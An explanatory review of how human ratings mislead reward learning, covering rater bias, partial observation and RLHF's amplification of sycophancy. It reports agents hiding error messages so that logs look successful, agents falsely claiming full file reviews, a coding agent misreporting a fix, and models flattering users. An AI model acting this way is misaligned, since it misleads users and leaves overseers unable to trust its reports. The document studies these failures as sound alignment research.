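Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's fault is easy to see next to B. Adding up the win rates gives B about 1.28 and A about 1.20. A standard reward model ranks answers by total wins when all pairs are equally common, so it will put B first.

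Xing's attention equation is a theoretical model, but the paper also includes two studies of existing data. The first used 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of models, apart from sampling noise. The deviation from zero was small but larger than noise would be likely to produce (p = 0.008). Pooling different users and questions could cause this deviation even if no one's attention lapsed.

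In the second study, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the true difference as others'. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. This was a perceptual task with a known right answer, and the result may not apply to rating long texts.

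### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

To remove a suspected systematic error, developers have to separate what a rater values from how the rater turns those values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone never determines this division. They call the part that turns values into behaviour the planner, and it includes all of a person's skill, biases and lapses.

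Their result covers human behaviour in general, including rating. Suppose a rater compares three answers to a medical question. A is confident and wrong, B is cautious and right, and C is a refusal. The rater always picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. Each row of the table accounts for all three choices.

| Explanation | Value of A, B, C | How the rater chooses | Best answer by these values |
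|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2, 1, 0 | Picks the higher value | A |
| Anti-rational, with opposite values | −2, −1, 0 | Picks the lower value | C |
| No values | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list of choices | None |
| Swayed by confidence | 1, 2, 0 | Adds 2 to a confident answer, then picks the higher total | B |

More comparisons will not settle what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows exactly how the person would act in every situation cannot rule out any set of values. For any set, there is a planner (a rule for choosing actions given values) that ignores those values and produces the observed behaviour. They also draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system then does, some set of values consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible. The ambiguities in the last section concerned only an additive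 constant or the strength of a preference, whereas here even the direction of the preference is undetermined.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short program can regenerate the ratings from any explanation that fits them by applying the planner to the values. No such explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the ratings.

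The absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. A program for the rational one takes the list of ratings, assigns a value of 1 to whatever the rater picked and 0 to everything else, and adds the instruction "pick the higher value". The anti-rational one reverses both the values and the instruction, which takes only a few more symbols. The third sets all values to zero and replays the list. A realistic explanation has to describe actual human values and biases separately, which takes more information than describing the behaviour alone. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the realistic one, and it cannot distinguish the realistic one from its mirror image, which is about equally long.

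This part of the argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that their conclusion holds for languages that seem reasonable.

Ruling out the absurd explanations requires an assumption about people, for instance that raters usually want correct medical advice. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and suggest that humans share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. Such an assumption easily rules out the anti-rational rater and the rater with no values. It is harder to choose between a rater who values confidence and one who is misled by it, which is the choice developers usually face. Xing's attention model has the same gap, because any set of scores fits the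 observed choices with suitable default leans.

### What an intervention can reveal

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower version of the problem, in which an observer wants to know only whether a user has a bias. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, sees whether each choice succeeded, and comes to favour the option that seems best. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The option then seems to this user to succeed 80% of the time, so the user's choices look exactly like those of an accurate user whose option actually succeeds 80% of the time.

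Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell two such users apart, however long it watches, if they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. In simulations, classifiers trained on up to 800 choices did no better than guessing. The proof applies to a static bias, which distorts outcomes in the same way whatever the user believes.

Confirmation bias differs in that the user discounts a failure more heavily the more they already trust the option. An observer can expose this bias by making a trusted option fail several times in a row, because a biased user will keep choosing it after an accurate user would have given up. In simulation, 16 rounds were enough to tell the two types apart with high reliability if the observer could force the user to keep trying the option, and 27 if the observer had to wait for the user to choose it. The test works because the observer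 caused the failures and therefore knows the outcomes.

The same test can fail for a static bias. If a user overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, forced failures affect this user and an accurate one in the same way. Even a successful test shows only that a bias of an assumed form is present, not what the user would choose without it. Biechy and colleagues had no human participants. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them. Whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias also remains open.

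### Knowing where raters fail

Developers might also get further if they knew which situations mislead raters. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much this knowledge is worth. In his model, a share α of contexts is hard. There are two possible worlds, plus and minus, which differ only in which outputs are better in the hard contexts. The value lost by using the policy suited to the wrong world is γ. In hard contexts, a rater picks the truly better output with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. In all other contexts the ratings are coin tosses. Gaikwad's theorem states that, after n queries, the expected loss of any learner in the worse of the two worlds is at least

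(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

This bound shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". If 5% of contexts are hard and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed loss is 17% of γ after 100 queries and 0.4% after 1,000. The theorem allows the real loss to vanish as well.

The model's definitions support a stronger conclusion than Gaikwad's proof reaches. Suppose a hard context has two outputs. In the plus world, output 1 is better and the rater picks it 60% of the time. In the minus world, output 2 is better and the rater picks it 40% of the time, so the rater still picks output 1 60% of the time. The ratings therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. The proof compares how often the rater is right, 60% against 40%, which nobody can observe without already knowing which output is better. Comparing the rater's choices instead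 makes the exponent zero, and the same inequality then gives a loss of at least γ/4 for any number of queries, so the gap does persist in this case.

The error also undermines his second theorem. It states that with an oracle that flags hard contexts, developers can reduce the expected loss to any target η with at most

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries, or about 4,600 in the example for a target of 1% of γ. The method is to take a majority vote over ratings in the flagged contexts. But that vote comes out the same way in both worlds, because the flag shows where raters are unreliable and not which output is better.

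Still, such a flag would be useful. Developers could stop trusting ratings in the flagged contexts and check those cases by other means. If they also knew that raters in those contexts are wrong more often than right, they could reverse the majority's choice. In Gaikwad's two-world model, a single reliable check would show which world is the real one. Real hard cases differ from one another, so developers would need many checks, but they could concentrate them in the flagged contexts.

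### How accurate a model of the rater has to be

Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows for every conceivable planner, including ones that no human resembles, so developers may need only a roughly correct account of human error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much an inferred reward changes when that account is slightly wrong. It studies demonstrations, in which a system infers a reward from what a person does, but the same question applies to ratings.

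Their encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for someone with the same reward. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action changes when the reward's parameters change. Halving the model's error D halves the bound.

The bound requires a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

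Without the condition, a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, but the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The person departs from the model only at the recorded actions, like a driver who favours one precise angle but not the angles next to it. Real people are unlikely to behave like this. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

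These findings weaken the pessimistic conclusion but don't overturn it. The bound helps developers whose model is already nearly right. However, they can't measure D from behaviour alone, because D depends on what the model predicts for the person's true reward. In the earlier example of a bonus for length, a model that omits the bonus fits the ratings perfectly by assigning the wrong values. A small error can also matter if it always favours the same kind of answer, because training will then push the policy towards such answers.

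An error about the type of bias can do much more damage. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) inferred rewards from simulated people with various known irrationalities. When the system was given the correct type of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes even improved inference. Modeling everyone as rational apart from random noise damaged inference by far more than any difference between the types of irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A system that models them as having normal foresight will infer that the distant reward can't be much larger.

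Another modest assumption is that people's errors fade as they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show that if a person's average loss per step falls to zero, a system can do almost as well as that person by copying their latest action. But no method can reliably recover the full reward from such a person. To recover it, the paper relies on the stronger assumption that the person's own reward estimates become accurate and that the person chooses among options by a Bradley–Terry-like rule.

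Either assumption suits someone who experiences the results of their choices, such as a viewer who learns which films they enjoy. Raters seldom get that feedback. A student who approves a faulty program after a few simple tests will probably never hear that it failed, and may approve the next one for the same reason.

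## Ratings given on partial evidence

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, and raters approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case and how the researchers addressed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

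These raters wanted the hand to grasp the object, not hover near it, but the video didn't show them whether it had. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that such ratings become useful again if developers know what the raters believed. If a rater approves a clip because they think the object is in the hand, developers can treat the approval as evidence that grasping, rather than hovering, is good.

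### What the rater thinks happened

Lang and colleagues developed this idea into a theory. They start from the ideal rater, a single person with sound values whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Their one change is that when the agent follows a trajectory s, the rater sees only O(s), such as a video or a log file, and different trajectories can look the same. The rater then forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each trajectory s′ that might have produced what they see. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, as long as the probabilities add up to one.

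The rater judges what they see by the average value of what might have happened. This average is the apparent return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

The choice formula stays the same, except that G_obs replaces G. Developers who assume that the rater saw everything will therefore mistake differences in apparent return for differences in value. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, over the one with the highest average value, J.

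Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. A rater who sees the hand in front of the ball is 90% sure it is a grasp. The hand can try to grasp the ball, which works 60% of the time and otherwise visibly knocks the ball away, or it can hover in front of the ball, which always looks the same to the rater as a grasp. On average, trying is worth 0.6 but appears to be worth 0.54, while hovering is worth 0 but appears to be worth 0.9.

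### Two ways to gain on appearances

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its value. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives its overestimation error, Ē⁺, and its underestimation error, Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and average value are both lower than the reference policy's.

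"Deceptive" describes an effect on the rater, and the definition doesn't require the system to intend it. It is less intuitive that overjustification is a problem, because it gives the rater a more accurate picture. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the remaining time to plan the next steps. Spending the whole hour on the report would leave the adviser better informed but waste most of the meeting.

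The main theorem assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater and that developers have unlimited comparisons, so that training reaches a policy with the highest possible apparent return. If the truly best policy has a higher true return than this trained policy but a lower apparent return, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the truly best one.

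The proof is short. A trajectory can't be both overestimated and underestimated, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy π gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which means Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower.

The argument holds wherever the rater's beliefs come from, so the result is very general, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be. Overestimation also doesn't prove that training selected the wrong policy, since a policy can look better than it is and still be the best available. Training can also select the wrong policy without any overestimation. In one of the paper's examples, the best option looks the same as a disastrous one, so training selects another option, which is better than it looks.

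### When hiding an error pays

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. The rater sees only the log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA and log the result, or try CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages. If CUDA installs successfully, the log shows it whether or not error messages are discarded. If it fails and the error messages are discarded, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

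The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 and a failed attempt costs 5, so a logged failure leaves a total of −4. A hidden failure costs a further r because the rater dislikes concealment. Let p_hide be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. This silent log then has an apparent return of

1 − p_hide · (5 + r)

After a failure, hiding the error looks better than logging it if this number is above −4, which means

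p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the value in the paper's table of experiments, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks there was a failure behind four out of five silent logs will still reward hiding failures. The next table gives the averages when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
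|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Ordinary training leads to hiding when the rater's suspicion is 50%, and to logging, which is truly best, when it is 90%. The threshold depends on how much the rater minds concealment (r), but not on how often the installation succeeds, because the two policies differ only after a failure. If r is 5, training stops favouring hiding at 50% suspicion, but if r is close to zero, suspicion has to be close to 100%. When the researchers trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

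Making raters more suspicious does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, since trying CUDA and logging the result has an average return of −2.5. But a rater with 90% suspicion gives the silent log an apparent return of −4.4. Training therefore favours overjustification, where the agent attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten and logs the result to show that it hid nothing.

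A less suspicious rater would reward hiding errors. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy when the success rate is between zero and one third. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces the same silent log as stopping when it fails and an impressive log when it succeeds.

### When suspicion rewards clutter

In the paper's second example, the log leaves out successes instead of errors. The agent installs Python and should then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A "verbose" option also records successes, but it fills the log with text the rater would rather not see.

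If stopping after Python is worth zero, a successful installation with the default command is worth 5, and a failed one with either command is worth -1. The verbose command's extra text reduces the value of a success by r. If the installation works half the time and r is 1, the default command is worth 2 on average and the verbose one 1.5.

Ordinary training never chooses the default command here. If the rater thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, skipping NumPy looks best, because the agent gets credit for the installation without risking a visible failure. Below 30%, the verbose command looks best, and the agent clutters the log to show that it did the work. For a success rate p, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

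Skipping NumPy meets the formal definition of overjustification as well as that of deceptive inflation, because it lowers both the true value and the underestimation error. The term "overjustification" therefore covers some cases in which the agent justifies nothing.

Lang and colleagues show that in some situations the rater could not prevent these failures by choosing differently. For example, an agent might have three possible actions. The best one usually leads to a good outcome but occasionally to a visibly bad one. The second always leads to a poor outcome that looks exactly like the good one, and the third always leads to the visibly bad one. Training picks the second action if the ratings favour the good appearance, because that action produces it every time, and the third if they favour the bad appearance.

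### If developers knew the rater's beliefs

In all these examples, the developers wrongly assume that the rater saw everything. Suppose instead that they know exactly what the rater saw and believed. The comparisons still reveal only apparent returns, but the developers can now write each one as an average of true values with known weights. To recover the true values, they must solve a set of equations, which may or may not have a unique solution.

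Write G for the list of true values of all trajectories and B for the table of belief probabilities that turns these values into apparent returns. Lang and colleagues also assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, and write Γ for the rule that adds them up. They prove that another list of values, G̃, predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

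G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a harmless constant. The set ker B contains every change in values that cancels out in all of the rater's averages, and im Γ contains every list of values that state rewards can produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes in both sets. If zero is the only such change, the comparisons determine the values up to a constant. Otherwise, part of the standard stays unknown even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect account of the rater's beliefs.

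In the CUDA example, developers can't recover the standard from the ratings. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, developers learn only that the average reward for success is 10. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 0 for success with error logging and 20 for success without it would fit the ratings equally well. With a 50% success rate, an agent trained on the second pair would discard error messages. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some reward values that fit the comparisons lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does. Developers could identify the true rewards only with further evidence, such as a complete record of some sessions or a truthful answer from the agent about what it did.

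In the NumPy example, the standard is recoverable. Suppose Python alone is worth 1 and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means NumPy is installed. Taking a completely empty log as zero, developers can infer these apparent returns:

- A failed NumPy installation without Python: −1
- A failed NumPy installation after Python: 0
- Python followed by a silent log: 5.5

The first shows that a failure costs 1, so the second implies that Python alone is worth 1. That is the value of one of the two trajectories that could lie behind the silent log. The value x of the other, in which NumPy is quietly installed, follows from

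5.5 = 0.9x + 0.1 · 1

which gives x = 6. Developers now know that a quiet installation is worth 5 more than skipping it, and Lang and colleagues' simulated agent did choose the default command once training corrected for the rater's beliefs. The calculation works because the model assumes that a failure costs the same with or without Python. If that were false, the silent log would again have more than one explanation.

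### Agents that report on their own work

People who use AI agents often see only a final message about a long series of actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how reliable such messages are. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files would have fitted into the models' context windows. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

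By this lenient measure, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share that misled in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed a full reading in eight, while Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 and never left the gap unmentioned.

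An admitted gap is like the logged failure in the CUDA example, while an unmentioned gap is like the log that recorded no failure. Of the 988 reports that admitted no unread files, only 366 came from complete reviews, so a user who assumed those reviews were complete would have been wrong 63% of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

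The benchmark had no human raters and involved no training, so it can't show that ratings caused this behaviour, but it does show that the conditions for deceptive inflation are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. One agent had reported fixing a database's set-up, but the routine it used discarded every SQL statement. These cases leave out any false report that went unchallenged.

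Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether people could tell from text alone if an agent had followed instructions about how to work, such as opening each file individually. Ten volunteers without relevant expertise labelled compliance in 29 matched pairs of sessions as genuine, partial or false. The main result excludes one volunteer who had information about the agent's tool use. The other nine agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority did not recognise compliance in any of the 15 items in which the agent had complied.

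Shin concludes that nobody can detect this kind of non-compliance from text, but the supporting theorem covers only the part of an agent's behaviour that can't be predicted from its text, and doesn't show how large that part is. Language models that judged the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels, so the text seems to have contained some information.

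The volunteers also did worse than guessing on the compliant sessions, where guessing should have identified about five of the 15. They apparently leaned towards suspicion. In Lang and colleagues' terms, they underestimated honest work, and raters who do that reward agents for proving their effort at the expense of the task. However, nine volunteers are weak evidence, and the sessions came from older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

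AI judges can also find fault too readily. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though it was instructed not to treat a lack of verification as evidence of a fault.

Seeing an agent's steps helps people catch some errors more than others. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) reports a user study in which people checked agents' work. In one task, an agent read a set of existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The final output gave little sign of this, but a view of the workflow exposed the missing link between the two steps. The task was still the hardest in both conditions. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, and the workflow was little help because the error was in the content.

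Raters can also have evidence that they don't check. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people comparing search-assisted chatbots preferred answers with more citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that those users did so whether or not the citations supported the claims, but that people comparing answers about scientific literature on its own platform clearly preferred correct citations. How much evidence a rater uses therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the interface.

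### Where the theory stops

Lang and colleagues' examples have only a few states, and their experiments use a simulated rater. The theory also assumes that the rater assigns a probability to every possible trajectory, which no person could do for a long task. Lang and Forré consider it more realistic to assume that people form beliefs about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Their version of the theory also covers raters who see everything but can't judge an important feature, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

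Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI itself tells the rater what happened. The equation behind their theorem still holds if the AI's report counts as part of the trajectory, but the rater then has to decide how far to trust a message from the system that the rating will train.

The theory's most questionable assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay the same while the policy changes. An agent that always tries CUDA and hides its errors produces a silent log only when the installation fails. A rater who noticed this would treat every silent log as a failure, and hiding errors would no longer raise the agent's ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy's average apparent return equals its average value if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but such a rater could judge the policy correctly without looking at any output.

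The researchers call this case unrealistic. Real raters probably fall somewhere in between, since they may see many outputs from the same system. But to learn the system's habits, they would have to find out what it had actually done in some of the cases with silent logs. Developers would also need new ratings whenever the policy changed. A silent log from an agent that hides its errors should get a lower rating than the same log from an agent that stopped for good reason, but a reward model that is given only the log will score them equally.

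## How optimisation enlarges a bias in the ratings

A reward model that slightly overrates one kind of answer can produce a policy that gives mostly that kind. Suppose users ask questions that contain a mistaken belief. The starting model endorses the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. The reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction, as it would if 73% of raters preferred the endorsement. Training can then raise the share of endorsements to 40%, 65% or 93%, depending on how much weight the developers give to the reward. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for endorsing a user's view even when it is wrong.

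### Why reward acts through an exponential

The growth follows from the exact solution of RLHF's KL-penalised objective, which re-weights the starting model's answers by exp(r/β). The exponential comes from the penalty. For a single prompt, the developers want the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

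−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets add up to some number Z. Dividing them by Z gives a probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second part depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The optimisation pressure is t = 1/β, and a one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by exp(t). In the example, the odds of flattery start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A pressure of 1 multiplies them by 2.7, which raises the share of flattering answers to 40%. A pressure of 2 multiplies them by 7.4 and raises the share to 65%, and a pressure of 4 raises it to 93%.

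A much weaker bias can have the same effect. If only 52.5% of raters prefer flattery, the score gap is 0.1, and a pressure of 10 (β = 0.1) again doubles the share to 40%. Real improvements grow by the same rule, which is why training works. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) also argues, in economic terms, that this reweighting improves outputs when the reward matches true quality and can amplify errors in the reward when it does not.

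### The condition for sycophancy to grow

Real flattering answers don't all get the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for the general case. Let g be 1 if an answer is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. Then

change in the share of sycophantic answers = Cov(g, exp(t · r)) / Z

The covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive if sycophantic answers have a higher average value of exp(t · r) than the others. Writing p for the starting share, and m₁ and m₀ for the average of exp(t · r) among sycophantic and other answers, the right-hand side becomes

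p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the example, a pressure of 1 gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small for a model that hardly ever flatters, but any share of flattering answers above zero can still grow. With a one-point gap, a starting share of 1% rises to 2.7% at pressure 1 and to 60% at pressure 5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, which is therefore true only at moderate pressure.

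When the pressure is weak, the average scores determine whether optimisation makes flattery more or less common. Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose flattering answers all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5%, which are excellent, score 3. Flattery has the higher average score, and at pressure 1 its share rises from 20% to 26%. At pressure 2 the excellent corrections dominate, and the share of flattery falls to 8%. A few flattering answers with exceptional scores would have the opposite effect.

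### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores to what they call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They convert the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer into log odds and average these over all mixed pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and developers have unlimited comparisons, this average equals the gap in average scores. A positive average therefore means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

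Raters can prefer flattery in most comparisons even when its average log odds of winning are negative. Suppose 80% of flattering answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 20% are so crude that they win only 2% of the time. Flattery wins 56% of its comparisons with corrections, but its average log odds are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 3.89, or about −0.1. Very weak optimisation would reduce flattery. But at pressure 1, the crude answers nearly disappear, the polished ones become more common, and flattery's share of all answers rises from 20% to 32%. The sign of the average therefore doesn't reliably predict whether ordinary training will increase flattery.

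If raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average scores is still at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where B is the average log odds, ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and every choice probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of five percentage points and δ = 0.1, B has to exceed 0.56 to guarantee a positive gap. That corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 64% of the time.

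Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They adapted questions from factual benchmarks so that the user either hesitantly suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as the smallest, with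 0.4 billion.

These percentages may partly reflect style, because the two sets of instructions could have produced different tones and lengths, and the researchers did not control for that. Some prompts also had no error to correct. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and in one of the published templates the user's guess is right.

The researchers then checked whether the score gaps predicted behaviour under best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic where corrections had scored higher. Across all prompts, a policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

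Even a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect under best-of-N sampling, because the method uses only the order of the scores. In the opening example, the chosen answer is a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the share of chosen answers that flatter is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, or 59% for N = 4 and 83% for N = 8. These shares would be the same if the gap were 0.01 points instead of one.

The best-of-N check supports the step from reward to behaviour, although a close match was likely because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers. The experiment did not measure any rater's bias, so the step from raters to reward depends on the theorems.

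### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop the growth. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

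λ = (1/t) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the opening example, m₁ is exp(t) and m₀ is 1, so λ is one point. The penalty cancels the bonus for flattery, so the share of flattering answers stays at its initial 20% whatever the pressure. Within each group, better-scored answers still become more likely, so training can keep improving other qualities.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical. A single penalty for all prompts can keep average sycophancy from rising, but sycophancy may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

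The method also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and training enlarges the detector's errors too. The table shows the share of flattering answers in the example, with λ = 1 in the last two columns.

| Pressure | No penalty | Perfect detector | Detector misses a quarter of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 65% | 20% | 39% |
| 4 | 93% | 20% | 78% |

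At pressure 2, even a penalty large enough to eliminate every detected case of flattery leaves the flattery rate at 32%, all in forms that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that such forms are common because an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement.

Developers must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from confirming correct ones. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

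### Whether people favour agreement

In the first large study of the question, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

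When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In best-of-N sampling, the same reward model picked more truthful answers when the conversation it was given included an explicit request from the user for the truth. So the reward model could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

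*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In three experiments, 2,405 participants read or discussed advice about a personal conflict with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Participants rated the affirming answers 9–15% higher in quality and, in the comparisons reported as percentages, were 13% more likely to say they would return. Those who received affirming answers also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

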